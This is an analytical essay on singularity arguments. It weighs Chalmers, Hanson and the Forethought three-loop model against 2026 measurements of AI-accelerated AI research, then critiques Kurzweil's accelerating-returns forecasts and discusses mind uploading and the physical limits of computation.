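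In a 1996 essay that Chalmers quotes, Yudkowsky gave the same timetable as Solomonoff's toy model, in which AIs keep speeding up their own computers and their speed doubles infinitely many times within four years. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and points out that it could happen without an intelligence explosion, and vice versa. If each generation were also 10% more intelligent than the last, both speed and intelligence would pass every finite level within the four years.

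No real computer could keep to this schedule. The eleventh doubling would take about 17 hours, the twentieth two minutes and the thirtieth about a tenth of a second. In that tenth of a second, the AIs would have to design a faster processor, manufacture it and move onto it. The series holds only if all of these steps speed up as the AIs think faster, but faster thinking does not speed up the etching of a chip.

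Chalmers wrote that even with ideal factories, relativity, quantum mechanics and a finite supply of energy would stop the process. He thought it might still raise speed and intelligence to their physical limits, which he assumed were far above the human brain. Yudkowsky's essay predicted a singularity by 2021. By 2010 it was labeled "obsolete", and he no longer endorsed the date or the argument from hardware trends.

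### Whether improvements get harder too quickly

Hanson objects that improvements get harder because designers make the easy ones first. A cleverer machine might therefore need all its extra intelligence just to keep improving at the old pace. The philosopher David Thorstad similarly argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* that the case for an explosion relies on implausible assumptions about growth.

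Past progress in AI supports Hanson's premise. According to *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, each big advance has required an exponential increase in computing power, data and human effort. But progress can accelerate even as improvements get harder, as long as the supply of research grows faster than the difficulty. The paper therefore examines how many times the output of research doubles when the input doubles. If output doubles more than once, progress speeds up after AI takes over the research. For computer hardware, the paper estimates that computing power per dollar has historically doubled about five times for each doubling of research.

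For AI software, they cite an estimate of 1.2 doublings of output for each doubling of thinking put in, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. In a simple model where the amount of AI research grows in step with the software's efficiency, a value of 1.2 means that each doubling of efficiency takes about 89% as long as the one before. At 0.4, each doubling takes nearly three times as long as the last, so progress becomes very slow but never stops completely. The range includes both Good's forecast and Hanson's, and the central estimate is only just on Good's side.

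Chalmers instead replies that proportionality doesn't have to hold forever. If a hundred increases of δ are enough for superintelligence, the thesis can fail at the next one without affecting his conclusion. This is a good answer to the objection that intelligence must have a limit somewhere, but it doesn't help much if improvements get harder early on, because the series could then stall a few steps above human level. So the way to settle the disagreement with Hanson and Thorstad is to measure how having more and better researchers affects research progress.

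### Three loops, and where factories come in

AI developers can get more out of the chips they have, design better chips, or make more of them. Davidson and colleagues describe a feedback loop for each, and expect AI to automate them in that order. Each newly automated loop would add to the earlier ones, giving three types of intelligence explosion. To measure the room for growth, they use effective compute as the unit, which counts better software as if it were extra hardware.

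| Type of explosion | What AI improves | Physical requirement | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for growth before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, data and other software | Existing computers | About 3 months to train a new model | About 50% | About 10¹³ times |
| AI-technology | Also the design of chips | Existing chip factories, adapted to new designs | Many months | About 75% | About 10⁶ times more |
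| Full-stack | Also the number of chips | Robots that mine materials and build and run factories | Years | About 90% | About 10⁵ times more, or 10¹⁴ if space-based collectors capture all the Sun's energy |

The percentages leave out human obstacles such as regulation and conflict.

A software explosion could happen inside existing data centres. The AI would need chips and electricity, but nobody would have to build anything new. In an AI-technology explosion, AI would do only the intellectual work, but engineers would have to test hardware in the physical world, and factories would have to make enough of the new chips to matter. One estimate is that matching the existing stock would take about twelve months. In a full-stack explosion, machines would also do the physical work.

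The purely informational type would be the most sudden but is the least certain to accelerate. A full-stack explosion is the most certain to accelerate because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots. That already meets the threshold of one doubling of output for each doubling of input, so any improvement in the robots lifts the loop above it. Someone who is confident of an explosion but thinks the software loop is too weak to sustain it is therefore making a forecast about industry as well as minds.

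### What the measurements of 2026 show

In November 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published the most detailed evidence so far of AI speeding up AI research. Its staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

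The estimate draws on an index that combines many benchmarks. On Anthropic's version of this index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

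Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR also saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

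Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Progress comes from better software and more computing power, and only the software side has sped up. If each had previously supplied half the progress, software would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Discovering software improvements takes labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments stays fixed, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so tripling that rate takes nine times the labour.

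Cotra's own range at this stage is four to nine times. After accounting for Hanson's objection that ideas get harder to find, she arrives at about ten times. Anthropic's employees informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times. This agreement gives her model some support, but self-reports of this kind are weak evidence.

The loop can double the speed of progress without running away. If r is 0.5, each improvement that people make eventually leads to one more in total (½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …), so progress becomes twice as fast and then stays at that pace. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, likewise separates the evidence that AI will soon automate its own research from evidence that progress will keep accelerating afterwards. He thought METR's findings strongly supported early automation, but he was more cautious about further acceleration, writing that it "still could go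 either way".

Davidson thinks the findings rule out one strong form of the bottleneck objection, which holds that a shortage of computing power for experiments makes extra labour nearly useless. If that were true, progress could not have doubled while only labour accelerated. The shortage could still start to matter later. Even without further acceleration, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times faster.

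*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) goes further. It forecasts that, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown, a company will reach the point in 2027 where it would choose to have its research done by AI systems alone rather than by the world's best human researchers working without AI. One of the group had previously given this only a 50% chance before 2029. The forecast starts from METR's estimate, so it shares that estimate's uncertainty about how much of the acceleration is due to AI.

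OpenAI measured something narrower, the share of research tasks that its agents finish without help. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that in October the agents completed 46% of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code for running finished models.

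The completion rate does not directly measure how much agents would speed up research. If research consisted entirely of such tasks and agents did 46% of them instantly, people would still have to do the other 54%, so the work would go at most about 1.9 times as fast. The true effect could be smaller, because research also involves choosing what to study, or larger, because agents can run experiments that nobody would otherwise have had time for.

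Google DeepMind's evidence is mixed. In October, according to Decrypt, the company reported that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The following month its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). In the article, the term covers AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug their successors, a much looser idea than Good's.

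Both statements can be true. If improvements are getting harder, a laboratory may need more and more help from AI just to keep progress steady. That help would then be a major factor in its gains, even though progress would be no faster than before.

All these figures concern software work at companies that already have their computers. They don't test whether AI can run a chip factory, let alone whether people will leave their bodies. Benchmarks also give a limited view of the software work itself, and METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

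### What follows for bodies and matter

Chalmers's second paper titled *The Singularity*, a reply to 26 commentaries on his 2010 article, defined a singularity as a rapid increase in intelligence to superintelligence, with each generation of systems creating the next. Deriving a physical result from this definition requires an additional premise, and the 2010 article shows what kind.

Chalmers imagines a capacity G that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, since better programmers can create still better programmers. He uses H for any capacity that people care about for its own sake, such as doing science, making weapons or being happy. An explosion in G produces an explosion in H only if the two are suitably linked, which Chalmers treats as a separate question for each H. He finds the link more plausible for science than for happiness. The abilities to rebuild a planet and to move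 a person's mind out of their brain would also count as H. An intelligence explosion might bring either, but the argument for the explosion does not show that it would.

Chalmers's argument involves human bodies at one point, where he counts people with brain implants as partly artificial, so an explosion could begin with them. But he expects living tissue to be too slow, and perhaps too limited in its structure, to take the explosion far. People would then either replace the biological part of the brain altogether or build wholly new systems. Replacing the brain would be bodily transcendence, but superintelligence wouldn't require it, because building new systems would be enough and need not change anyone's body.

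The claim leaves people's fate just as open. Chalmers lists a cure for all known diseases among the possible benefits of an explosion, and the end of the human race among its dangers. Thorstad describes the singularity hypothesis as including a break in history after which "our fate depends largely on how we interact with artificial agents".

Whether the explosion transforms matter depends on its type. A software explosion would change what existing computers do and could leave their surroundings unchanged. A full-stack explosion requires more and more mines, factories and robots, so it would transform matter to that extent, and collecting all the Sun's energy would make the transformation enormous. But all three types obey physical law, and the estimates of how far each could go assume that it would stop at physical limits.

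## Kurzweil's claim: acceleration, merging with machines and an intelligent universe

Kurzweil expects people to merge with machines as the machines improve, whereas Good's and Chalmers's arguments do not depend on what happens to human bodies. In *The Six Epochs*, the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) describes the Singularity both as a future period in which technology changes so quickly and deeply that "human life will be irreversibly transformed" and as "the culmination of the merger" between human biology and technology. Only the second description requires human bodies to change, and most of Kurzweil's evidence supports the first.

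### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns holds that each advance in technology supplies tools for making the next one, so progress speeds up. He treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution. In 2005 he wrote that the rate of "paradigm shift", meaning change in basic technical approach, was doubling every ten years, and that the power of information technology was doubling about every year.

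He illustrates the effect with lily pads that double every few days. While they cover less than 1 per cent of a lake, its owner sees no danger and goes on holiday. Seven more doublings multiply the pads by 128, enough to cover the whole lake. The sequencing of the human genome is a better example because it happened. In 1990, biochemists who had spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the genome doubted that anyone could finish the job in fifteen years. If output doubles annually, a project that starts at that pace takes a little over thirteen years. Researchers declared the sequence complete in 2003.

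In an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005), he turns the law into equations. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Suppose that computing power is proportional to W, and that people gain new knowledge in proportion to computing power. Then

dW/dt = kW

which is ordinary exponential growth. But a successful industry also attracts more money and people. If those resources grow exponentially too, at a rate c, the equation becomes

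dW/dt = keᶜᵗW

and the doubling time of W shrinks by the same proportion every year. This is Kurzweil's double exponential. As evidence he reports that computing power doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years around the middle, and every year by 2005.

He also considered dW/dt = W², which gives hyperbolic growth, but rejected it partly because the historical figures matched a double exponential. He says twice in the first chapter that growth rates stay finite, though the curve will look vertical to unenhanced people.

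The derivation assumes that each addition to knowledge increases computing power by the same amount. Kurzweil thinks this is conservative, since improvements in circuits, wiring and algorithms multiply one another's effects. But if Hanson is right that designers make the easy improvements first, k falls as W rises, and growing resources may only keep progress steady.

### Twenty thousand years of progress in a century

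Kurzweil predicts that, measured at the rate of the year 2000, the twenty-first century will produce roughly 20,000 years of progress, compared with roughly 20 in the twentieth century.

The arithmetic is easy to check. If the rate is 1 in 2000 and doubles every decade, it reaches 2 in 2010, 4 in 2020 and 1,024 in 2100. Counting each decade at the rate it ends with gives

10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years.

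Kurzweil seems to have counted this way, because the same method yields his twenty years for the twentieth century. It also yields his estimate that the next hundred years' worth of progress would take twenty-five calendar years (20 + 40 + 40). But it credits every year with a speed that technology reaches only at the end of the decade. If the rate rises continuously, the total is

(10/ln 2) × (2¹⁰ − 1) ≈ 14,800 years.

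The twentieth century's total also shrinks, to about fourteen years, so either way the twenty-first century brings 1,024 times as much progress as the twentieth. The choice of doubling time matters far more. If the rate doubled every twenty years instead of every ten, the continuous total for the twenty-first century would be about 900 years. Progress has no standard unit, so it would be hard to refute a critic who preferred the slower rate.

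The historian Michael Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, disputes a related passage, in which Kurzweil writes that the next twenty years' worth of progress would take fourteen years, and the twenty after that only seven. Bess continues the halving and calculates that by the fifteenth step, less than thirty years into the future, all the technological change of the twentieth century would take about eight hours, which he considers absurd.

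It would be absurd, but halving the wait each time produces hyperbolic growth, and Kurzweil's rule is exponential. If the rate doubles every decade, the successive waits are about 12.5 years, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4. The fifteenth is about eleven months, and the total wait grows without limit. Kurzweil's round numbers made the mistake easy to make. It doesn't affect Bess's more general objection that exponential growth in the real world always stops. Even a nuclear chain reaction ends when it uses up its uranium or blows it apart.

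### S-curves

Growth that runs into a limit often follows an S-curve. In the simplest version,

dA/dt = kA(1 − A/L)

where L is the limit. When A is 1 per cent of L, it grows at 99 per cent of the exponential rate. It gains most per year when it is halfway to the limit, and then it slows. Someone with data from the early part of the curve cannot tell how high L is, or whether there is a limit at all.

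The physicist Theodore Modis combined lists of major events, from the origin of life to the transistor, and grouped the events into 28 clusters that he called canonical milestones. Kurzweil reprints them as evidence of continual acceleration, but Modis fitted an S-curve to them and argued that the pace of change is already near its peak and will decline.

Kurzweil agrees that any single technology follows an S-curve, but he argued in a talk for the website Edge that another technology takes over when one reaches its limits. A series of S-curves, each beginning as the last one flattens, can add up to a long exponential. In computing, relays replaced electromechanical calculators, and were followed by vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Engineers kept shrinking vacuum tubes until they could no longer maintain the vacuum, then switched to transistors. He expected three-dimensional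 circuits to come next.

This is a good description of a century of computing. It is weaker as a general law of progress, because a technology that reaches its limit doesn't always have a successor. Kurzweil also accepts that physics sets a final limit on computation, so he and Modis disagree about how far away that limit is, which past milestones cannot settle.

### The knee of the curve and the countdown chart

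In 2005 Kurzweil thought progress was reaching the "knee of the curve", the stage at which people begin to notice an exponential trend. A publisher's summary of one of his chapters defines the knee as the point where the curve turns from largely horizontal to largely vertical. But where an exponential seems to bend depends on the scale of the graph. On a graph covering a century, the curve for a quantity that doubles every decade still looks almost flat at year 50, when it is at 3 per cent of its final height. On a graph that stops at year 50, the same point is at the top of a steep rise.

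Kevin Kelly centres his critique on this objection in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*. He includes graphs by Philip Winston that extend a progress curve ten years at a time, so that each point where the curve looked vertical becomes part of the flat section. Kelly concludes that the singularity is a mirage that moves with the observer.

He also attacks Kurzweil's chart "Countdown to Singularity", which plots the time from each event to the next against how long ago the event occurred, with both axes logarithmic. Two billion years separate the origin of life from complex cells, while fourteen years separate the personal computer from the World Wide Web, and the points in between lie close to a straight line. Kurzweil anticipated the complaint that he had chosen the events to fit, and showed that fifteen different lists give much the same line.

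The line stops about thirty years before the book's publication. The blogger Kevin Drum extended it and found that it put the singularity at the present day. The chart's axes produce this result. On a line like this, the gap to the next event is always roughly the same fraction of the time left before the present. If the fraction is a half, the events fall 1,600, 800, 400, 200 and 100 years ago, and so on, with infinitely many before today. The pattern therefore runs to infinity at whatever date the person drawing the chart calls the present. It is also hyperbolic, which doesn't match Kurzweil's own doubling every decade.

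Kelly adds that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the same chart in 1800 and found the singularity happening then. This is nearly right, because moving the present back two centuries hardly shifts events that are a million years old, which fill most of the chart. Only the last few points would look different, and Franklin would no doubt have added recent inventions that seemed important to him. The chart is therefore reasonable evidence that major changes have come closer together over billions of years, but it can't be used to predict when the next one will come.

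Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, answered that his metaphor refers to the event horizon around a black hole, not to a point of infinity. Density at the horizon is finite, but high enough to make seeing past it difficult. He chose "difficult" over "impossible" because black holes give off faint radiation that probably carries some information about what is inside.

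That addresses infinity, which Kurzweil had already disclaimed, but Kelly's point was that nothing on the curve shows where the horizon is. Kurzweil has a better defence in his comparison with the brain. He estimates that a human brain performs about 10¹⁶ calculations per second and all human brains together about 10²⁶. In 2005 he projected that $1,000 would buy the computing power of one brain around 2023 and of all human brains around 2049. With a fixed threshold, he can put a date on an exponential curve, which Franklin could not have done.

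The method also tolerates large errors. Kurzweil allows that simulating every neuron in detail might take 10¹⁹ calculations per second, a thousand times more. At one doubling a year, that would add only ten years. But the method predicts only when computing power will be cheap, not when software will be as capable as a brain or when the two will be connected.

### Six epochs

Kurzweil places the Singularity in a six-epoch history of the universe. Information takes a new form in each epoch, and the processes of one epoch build the next.

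| Epoch | Where the information is | How it leads to the next |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Physics and chemistry | The structure of atoms | Carbon forms complex molecules, and DNA evolves |
| 2. Biology | DNA | Evolution produces brains |
| 3. Brains | Neural patterns | Humans use reasoning and thumbs to make tools |
| 4. Technology | Designs for hardware and software | Technology masters the methods of biology, including intelligence |
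| 5. Merger of technology and human intelligence | Brains and machines together | A mostly nonbiological intelligence spreads outwards |
| 6. The universe wakes up | Matter and energy organised for computation | |

The Singularity begins in the fifth epoch and spreads from Earth to the rest of the universe in the sixth.

The first four epochs are history and the last two are forecasts, which do not simply continue the earlier pattern. DNA still works as it did before there were brains, and technology has so far left brains much as they were. Going by these transitions, intelligent machines might appear alongside people who stay biologically unchanged, so Kurzweil needs a separate reason to expect a merger. He argues that biological intelligence is more or less fixed, so people who want to keep up will have to add to it.

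Kurzweil calls saturation with intelligence "the destiny of the universe". Bess objects that nobody inside history can confirm or refute a claim about where all of history is going. He also points out how close the Cuban missile crisis came to ending human history in 1962. Kurzweil's claim of destiny is difficult to reconcile with his own acknowledgment that disaster is possible. He writes that the Singularity will also amplify people's ability to act on their destructive inclinations, and that "its full story has not yet been written".

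### Bodies, matter and the speed of light

Early in the first chapter, Kurzweil calls human bodies "frail" and in need of tedious maintenance, and writes that the Singularity "will allow us to transcend these limitations". He predicts that people will be able to live as long as they want, which he distinguishes from living forever.

He expects the change to be gradual. Genetic engineering and other biotechnology would first slow or reverse ageing. Nanobots, robots the size of blood cells, would then complete this work by repairing the body from inside. Billions of them in the brain's capillaries would later exchange signals with neurons and add to a person's intelligence. If the artificial part of someone's mind came to equal the biological part and then doubled in power every year, the biological part would supply less than a thousandth of the total after ten years. The brain would by then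 matter little, although the person would not have left it at any particular moment.

Kurzweil forecasts that technology will replace human biology, but that people will still have bodies of some kind. He describes redesigned organs, virtual bodies, and bodies made of "foglets", tiny robots that link together to form any shape.

Kurzweil did not expect everyone to take part. In the Edge talk he said that people who chose to stay biological "really won't notice" the Singularity, except that machines would look after all their needs. About four years later he wrote that these were exactly the people to whom the Singularity would look like a rupture in history. He never quite reconciles the two accounts, but in both of them some humans keep the bodies they were born with when the Singularity happens.

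In the same talk, Kurzweil also expected that within ten years, by around 2011, medicine would add more than a year to life expectancy every year, so that people could stay ahead of death. Life expectancy has risen much more slowly than that. Kelly was sceptical for other reasons. He argued in The Technium that superhuman AI would not ensure immortality, because selves might not be portable, people might dislike the engineered bodies, or intelligence alone might not overcome death quickly.

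In the sixth epoch, after the Singularity, intelligence would reorganise nearby matter and energy to compute as efficiently as physics allows, and then spread outwards. Kurzweil does not expect this intelligence to consume everything. In one of the dialogues that end his chapters, a character worries that her biological body will waste valuable matter. He replies that her body is only a tiny fraction of what is available, and that the whole biosphere is less than a millionth of the matter and energy in the solar system, so it is worth keeping.

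Kurzweil is much more cautious about escaping physical law. He calls getting round the speed of light "highly speculative", but says there are hints it may be possible. In support, he cites in a note an analysis of a natural nuclear reactor in Gabon, which suggested that a constant related to the speed of light had changed slightly over two billion years, though he adds that the finding needs confirmation. Later in the book he discusses wormholes, hypothetical shortcuts through space, and says his projections for this century do not assume that anything travels faster than light. In the epilogue he imagines intelligence creating and colonising other universes, which he also calls speculative.

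None of these would break the laws of nature as they actually are. If wormholes exist, they are part of physics, and a civilisation that used one would be exploiting a law that people had misunderstood. Kurzweil is less careful when he adds that the vast intelligence of the future will be able to exploit any subtle exception that exists. An effect can be real but too small to use, or require too many resources.

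### What Kurzweil means by "transcend"

In a section of the book called "The Singularity as Transcendence", Kurzweil defines "transcend" as "to go beyond". He rejects "an ornate dualist view" in which transcendent things are "not of this world", and insists that the Singularity will take place in the material world. He says people go beyond the ordinary powers of matter through patterns. For example, strokes of paint are only paint until an artist arranges them, and components become a working machine when someone assembles them correctly.

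He applies the same idea to people. The body continually replaces its molecules, some within minutes, but their arrangement lasts. Others call him a materialist, but he prefers "patternist".

By this definition, transcendence is already everywhere. A song transcends its notes, and a human being transcends carbon and water without any change to the body. But Kurzweil also means a physical change. His book's subtitle, *When Humans Transcend Biology*, says that people will go beyond biology, and the chapters on nanobots and redesigned organs describe how. This is consistent with his view that a person is a pattern of information, since a pattern always needs some material to hold it, and he expects people to change the material.

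The pattern view also raises a problem, which Kurzweil admits. If someone scanned him in his sleep and built an exact copy, the copy would share his pattern, but he would still be lying in bed. He concludes that the copy would be someone else, and that destroying the original would kill him. Yet replacing his brain a little at a time seems harmless, and it has the same result as making a copy and destroying the original. He leaves the puzzle open and still holds the pattern view. A reader who takes his doubts seriously could accept every forecast about brain scanning and still deny that anyone would survive the move into a computer.

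Kurzweil's language about God follows from the same ideas. *Ray Kurzweil and the Postsecularization Hypothesis* (Cannon, 2014) collects many examples, including his reply of "not yet" when asked in the documentary *Transcendent Man* whether God exists. Kurzweil argues that evolution produces more knowledge, beauty and love, qualities that monotheists attribute to God without limit. In his view, evolution therefore moves towards God but never arrives, because its products remain finite. He says that a universe filled with intelligence would become conscious, and adds, "That's about as close to God as I can imagine", which Philosophy Now's *The Singularity Is Near by Ray Kurzweil* also quotes.

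Kurzweil writes that the Singularity will "infuse the universe with spirit". By "spirit" he means consciousness, which the universe would get from matter turned into computers. He thinks no scientific test can settle whether such matter would be conscious. So when he predicts that the universe will "wake up", he is predicting that it will become conscious as well as compute.

Critics have good grounds for linking Kurzweil's Singularity with the body. Faruque (2025), in *Immortality through AI*, describes it as a threshold after which enhancement supposedly lets people transcend biological constraints such as ageing, which is close to Kurzweil's own wording. Kurzweil (2006), in *Reinventing humanity*, an article for *The Futurist*, also moves straight from the pace of change to combining human brain power with machines. The reading would be unfair only if someone extended it to Vinge or Good.

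### The 2024 sequel

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil removes most of the remaining ambiguity. He describes people merging with AI and multiplying their computational power millions of times, then writes, "This event is what I mean by the Singularity." He repeats that the word is a metaphor and that nothing will become infinite. He again describes six epochs, and in the sixth, matter becomes "computronium", his term for matter organised to compute at the greatest possible density.

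Kurzweil has kept both of his dates. He expects a machine to pass a demanding Turing test by 2029, which means that judges conversing by text cannot tell it from a person. He has bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that this will happen, under rules much harder than usual. Passing the test would open the fifth epoch, and he expects the Singularity to follow around 2045. The New Republic's *The Prophet* found him even more confident than before.

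The main change is in how Kurzweil expects people to merge with machines. In 2005 he emphasised intelligence inside the skull, in nanobots. He now expects that in the 2030s nanotechnology will connect the upper layers of the neocortex, the part of the brain responsible for abstract thought, to virtual neurons in the cloud. At first the artificial part of the mind would have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part, and by 2045 people would have extended their minds many millions of times. Much of a person's thinking would then take place in data centres, while the body stayed where it was.

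His figures for computing have also changed. In 2005 he wrote that computing power was doubling about every year, and in 2024 he put the doubling time at about sixteen months. By then, an inflation-adjusted dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, which is 13.5 doublings in roughly eighteen years. Annual doubling would have multiplied it by about 260,000.

The comparison is less damaging to Kurzweil's claim over a longer period. He also reports that a dollar buys 1.6 trillion times as much computing as in 1959. Together the two figures imply that the doubling time averaged about twenty months between 1959 and 2005, and about sixteen months since then. The doubling time has therefore shortened, as a double exponential requires, but it is still longer than the one he thought computers had already reached in 2005. These averages depend heavily on which machines are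 compared at the start and end of each period.

In late 2026, Kurzweil's forecast for machines looks much better than his forecast for bodies. When he was writing early drafts of the sequel, the consensus on the forecasting website Metaculus put human-level AI in the 2040s or 2050s. By May 2022 it matched his date of 2029, and it later moved as early as 2026. Some forecasters, including Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, now expect companies to prefer AI systems to the best human researchers in 2027. Many observers dismissed Kurzweil's date when he first gave it in 1999, but it may turn out to be slightly too late.

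Implants that connect brains to computers, by contrast, are still medical devices, and none gives a healthy person a larger neocortex. Kurzweil expects that within about a decade of the sequel, simple versions will affect daily life as much as smartphones do, so this forecast has not failed. But progress in AI supports it less than he had reason to hope in 2005, when he expected scientists to understand every region of the brain in detail within two decades and AI software to draw on what they learned. That knowledge would also have helped engineers connect brains to computers.

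The two decades are over, and neuroscientists still do not have that understanding. Developers built capable AI anyway, largely by training neural networks on enormous amounts of data. Kurzweil thinks these networks re-create the powers of the neocortex. Even if he is right, developers can build a program that does the same work as the neocortex without surgeons learning how to connect the two.

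## What physical transcendence could mean, and what physics allows

Kurzweil's forecast combines redesigned bodies, a universe turned into computers and, more tentatively, a way around the speed of light. Other writers had begun to separate such ideas before his book appeared. In the 1998 discussion of Vinge's essay, Damien Broderick reported that Sandberg had sorted the proposed singularities into three kinds. In the Transcension, people use augmentation or uploading to become something completely different and unknowable. The other two are the inflexion point, when progress on a huge S-curve begins to slow, and the prediction horizon.

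Sandberg called the Transcension the most dangerous version because it was the most overwhelming. He had seen many discussions end with someone saying that nobody can predict anything about the world after it, much as a believer might appeal to God's will. People who accept the idea are also tempted to treat the event as destiny, and many of them feel helpless. These objections concern the idea's effect on people's thinking, so they would hold even if a Transcension were possible.

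Only the Transcension requires human bodies to change, and Sandberg left it out of his later list of nine meanings. Broderick thought a Transcension might go far beyond uploading, to include engineering space and time, creating new universes and rewriting the laws of physics. The term is too broad to test because it covers both brain implants and new universes, so the three senses of physical transcendence need stricter definitions.

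### Three separate senses

Bodily transcendence occurs when a person born with a biological body survives without it, or with so little of it left that losing the rest would make no difference.

Transformation of matter means that intelligence, human or artificial, reorganises matter and energy on a planetary or larger scale, using only processes that known physics permits. Kurzweil's sixth epoch is an extreme example.

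Nothing can break the true laws of nature, so escaping physical law has to mean escaping today's best-tested laws. Minds would escape those laws if they could signal faster than light, compute without limit, or leave the physical universe.

| Sense | A case where it happens without the other two |
|---|---|
| Bodily transcendence | Surgeons gradually replace a patient's brain and body with electronics that work at the ordinary human pace, and she goes home to an unchanged town |
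| Transformation of matter | Robots take the planet Mercury apart to build solar collectors, while everyone on Earth remains flesh and blood |
| Escape from physical law | Physicists with ordinary bodies send a message across their laboratory faster than light |

None of these cases involves a superhuman mind, and whether such a mind could bring them about is a separate question.

### Does a copied pattern carry the person?

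Mind uploading is the most complete form of bodily transcendence. Suppose a machine destroys Anna's brain while scanning it in complete detail, and a computer then runs a simulation built from the scan. Something wakes up that remembers Anna's childhood and recognises her friends.

Whether engineers could make such a copy depends partly on how brains work. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter assumes that a powerful enough computer could simulate everything in nature, including human minds and bodies. The physicist Roger Penrose disagrees, because he thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers answers that Penrose still regards the brain as a mechanical system, so engineers might build an artificial one that uses the same processes. The 1982 proof that no device can copy an unknown quantum state would matter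 only if being Anna depended on the exact quantum state of her brain.

The copy might also behave exactly like Anna and feel nothing. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block have argued that a working emulation of a brain might have no mind. Chalmers holds that a system with the same internal computational structure as a brain would share the important features of that brain's mental life, including consciousness. But even if he is right, the conscious being in the computer could be someone other than Anna.

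On the pattern view, Anna has survived, because the computer has her pattern. Kurzweil holds this view, and the roboticist Hans Moravec defended it in *Mind Children* (1988).

Suppose that technicians run two copies of the scan, one in Tokyo and one in Toronto. Each has Anna's pattern, so by the same reasoning each is Anna. But if both are Anna, they are the same person, and they clearly are not, because within a second they are looking at different rooms, and one could die while the other lived for centuries. At least one copy must therefore be a new person, and nothing about either copy identifies it as the real Anna.

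A defender of the pattern view could add a rule that a person survives only if there is exactly one copy. Whether Anna wakes up in Tokyo would then depend on whether a technician in Toronto presses a button, although the button changes nothing in Tokyo. The defender could instead treat a person as something like a novel, which exists as long as any copy of it does. On that view, deleting the Toronto copy would not kill anyone. Hutter points out that copying a virtual life would require only the memory to store it and the computing power to run it, and he expects this to affect the value of life well before any singularity.

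The philosopher Derek Parfit drew a more radical conclusion from cases like this. He argued that people should care about whether someone in the future continues their memories and character, not about identity itself, and that two people can do this as well as one. Anna could then regard both copies as a good outcome without having to decide which of them she is.

Chalmers thinks gradual replacement is the safest method. If surgeons replaced 1 per cent of a brain with equivalent circuits every month for 100 months, it would be hard to identify a month in which the patient died. He is reasonably confident that a person would survive this, and less sure that they would survive a scan that destroyed the brain at once. Gradual replacement avoids creating two candidates for the same person, but engineers could still duplicate the finished circuits afterwards, which would raise the same problem.

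Experiments could show whether a copy behaves like Anna, but not whether she has survived. Someone who rejects the pattern view could look at a world of contented uploads and conclude that humans had died out and left convincing copies behind. Bodily transcendence therefore depends on a philosophical premise as well as on technology. Even if the premise is true, uploading alone would not produce a deeper mind, since an upload that only runs faster is weakly superhuman by Vinge's standard.

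### How far present computers are from the limits

Large numbers of uploads, or a planet turned into a computer, would need a great deal of computing power. The physicist Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, worked out how much a kilogram of matter could provide. In quantum mechanics, a system with energy E needs a time of at least πħ/2E to change into a state that anyone could tell apart from the first, where ħ is a constant of nature, about 1.0545 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. A computer with energy E can therefore perform at most 2E/πħ logical operations per second. By Einstein's formula E = mc², a kilogram of matter contains 8.99 × 10¹⁶ joules, so its limit is

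2 × (8.99 × 10¹⁶) / (π × 1.0545 × 10⁻³⁴) ≈ 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second.

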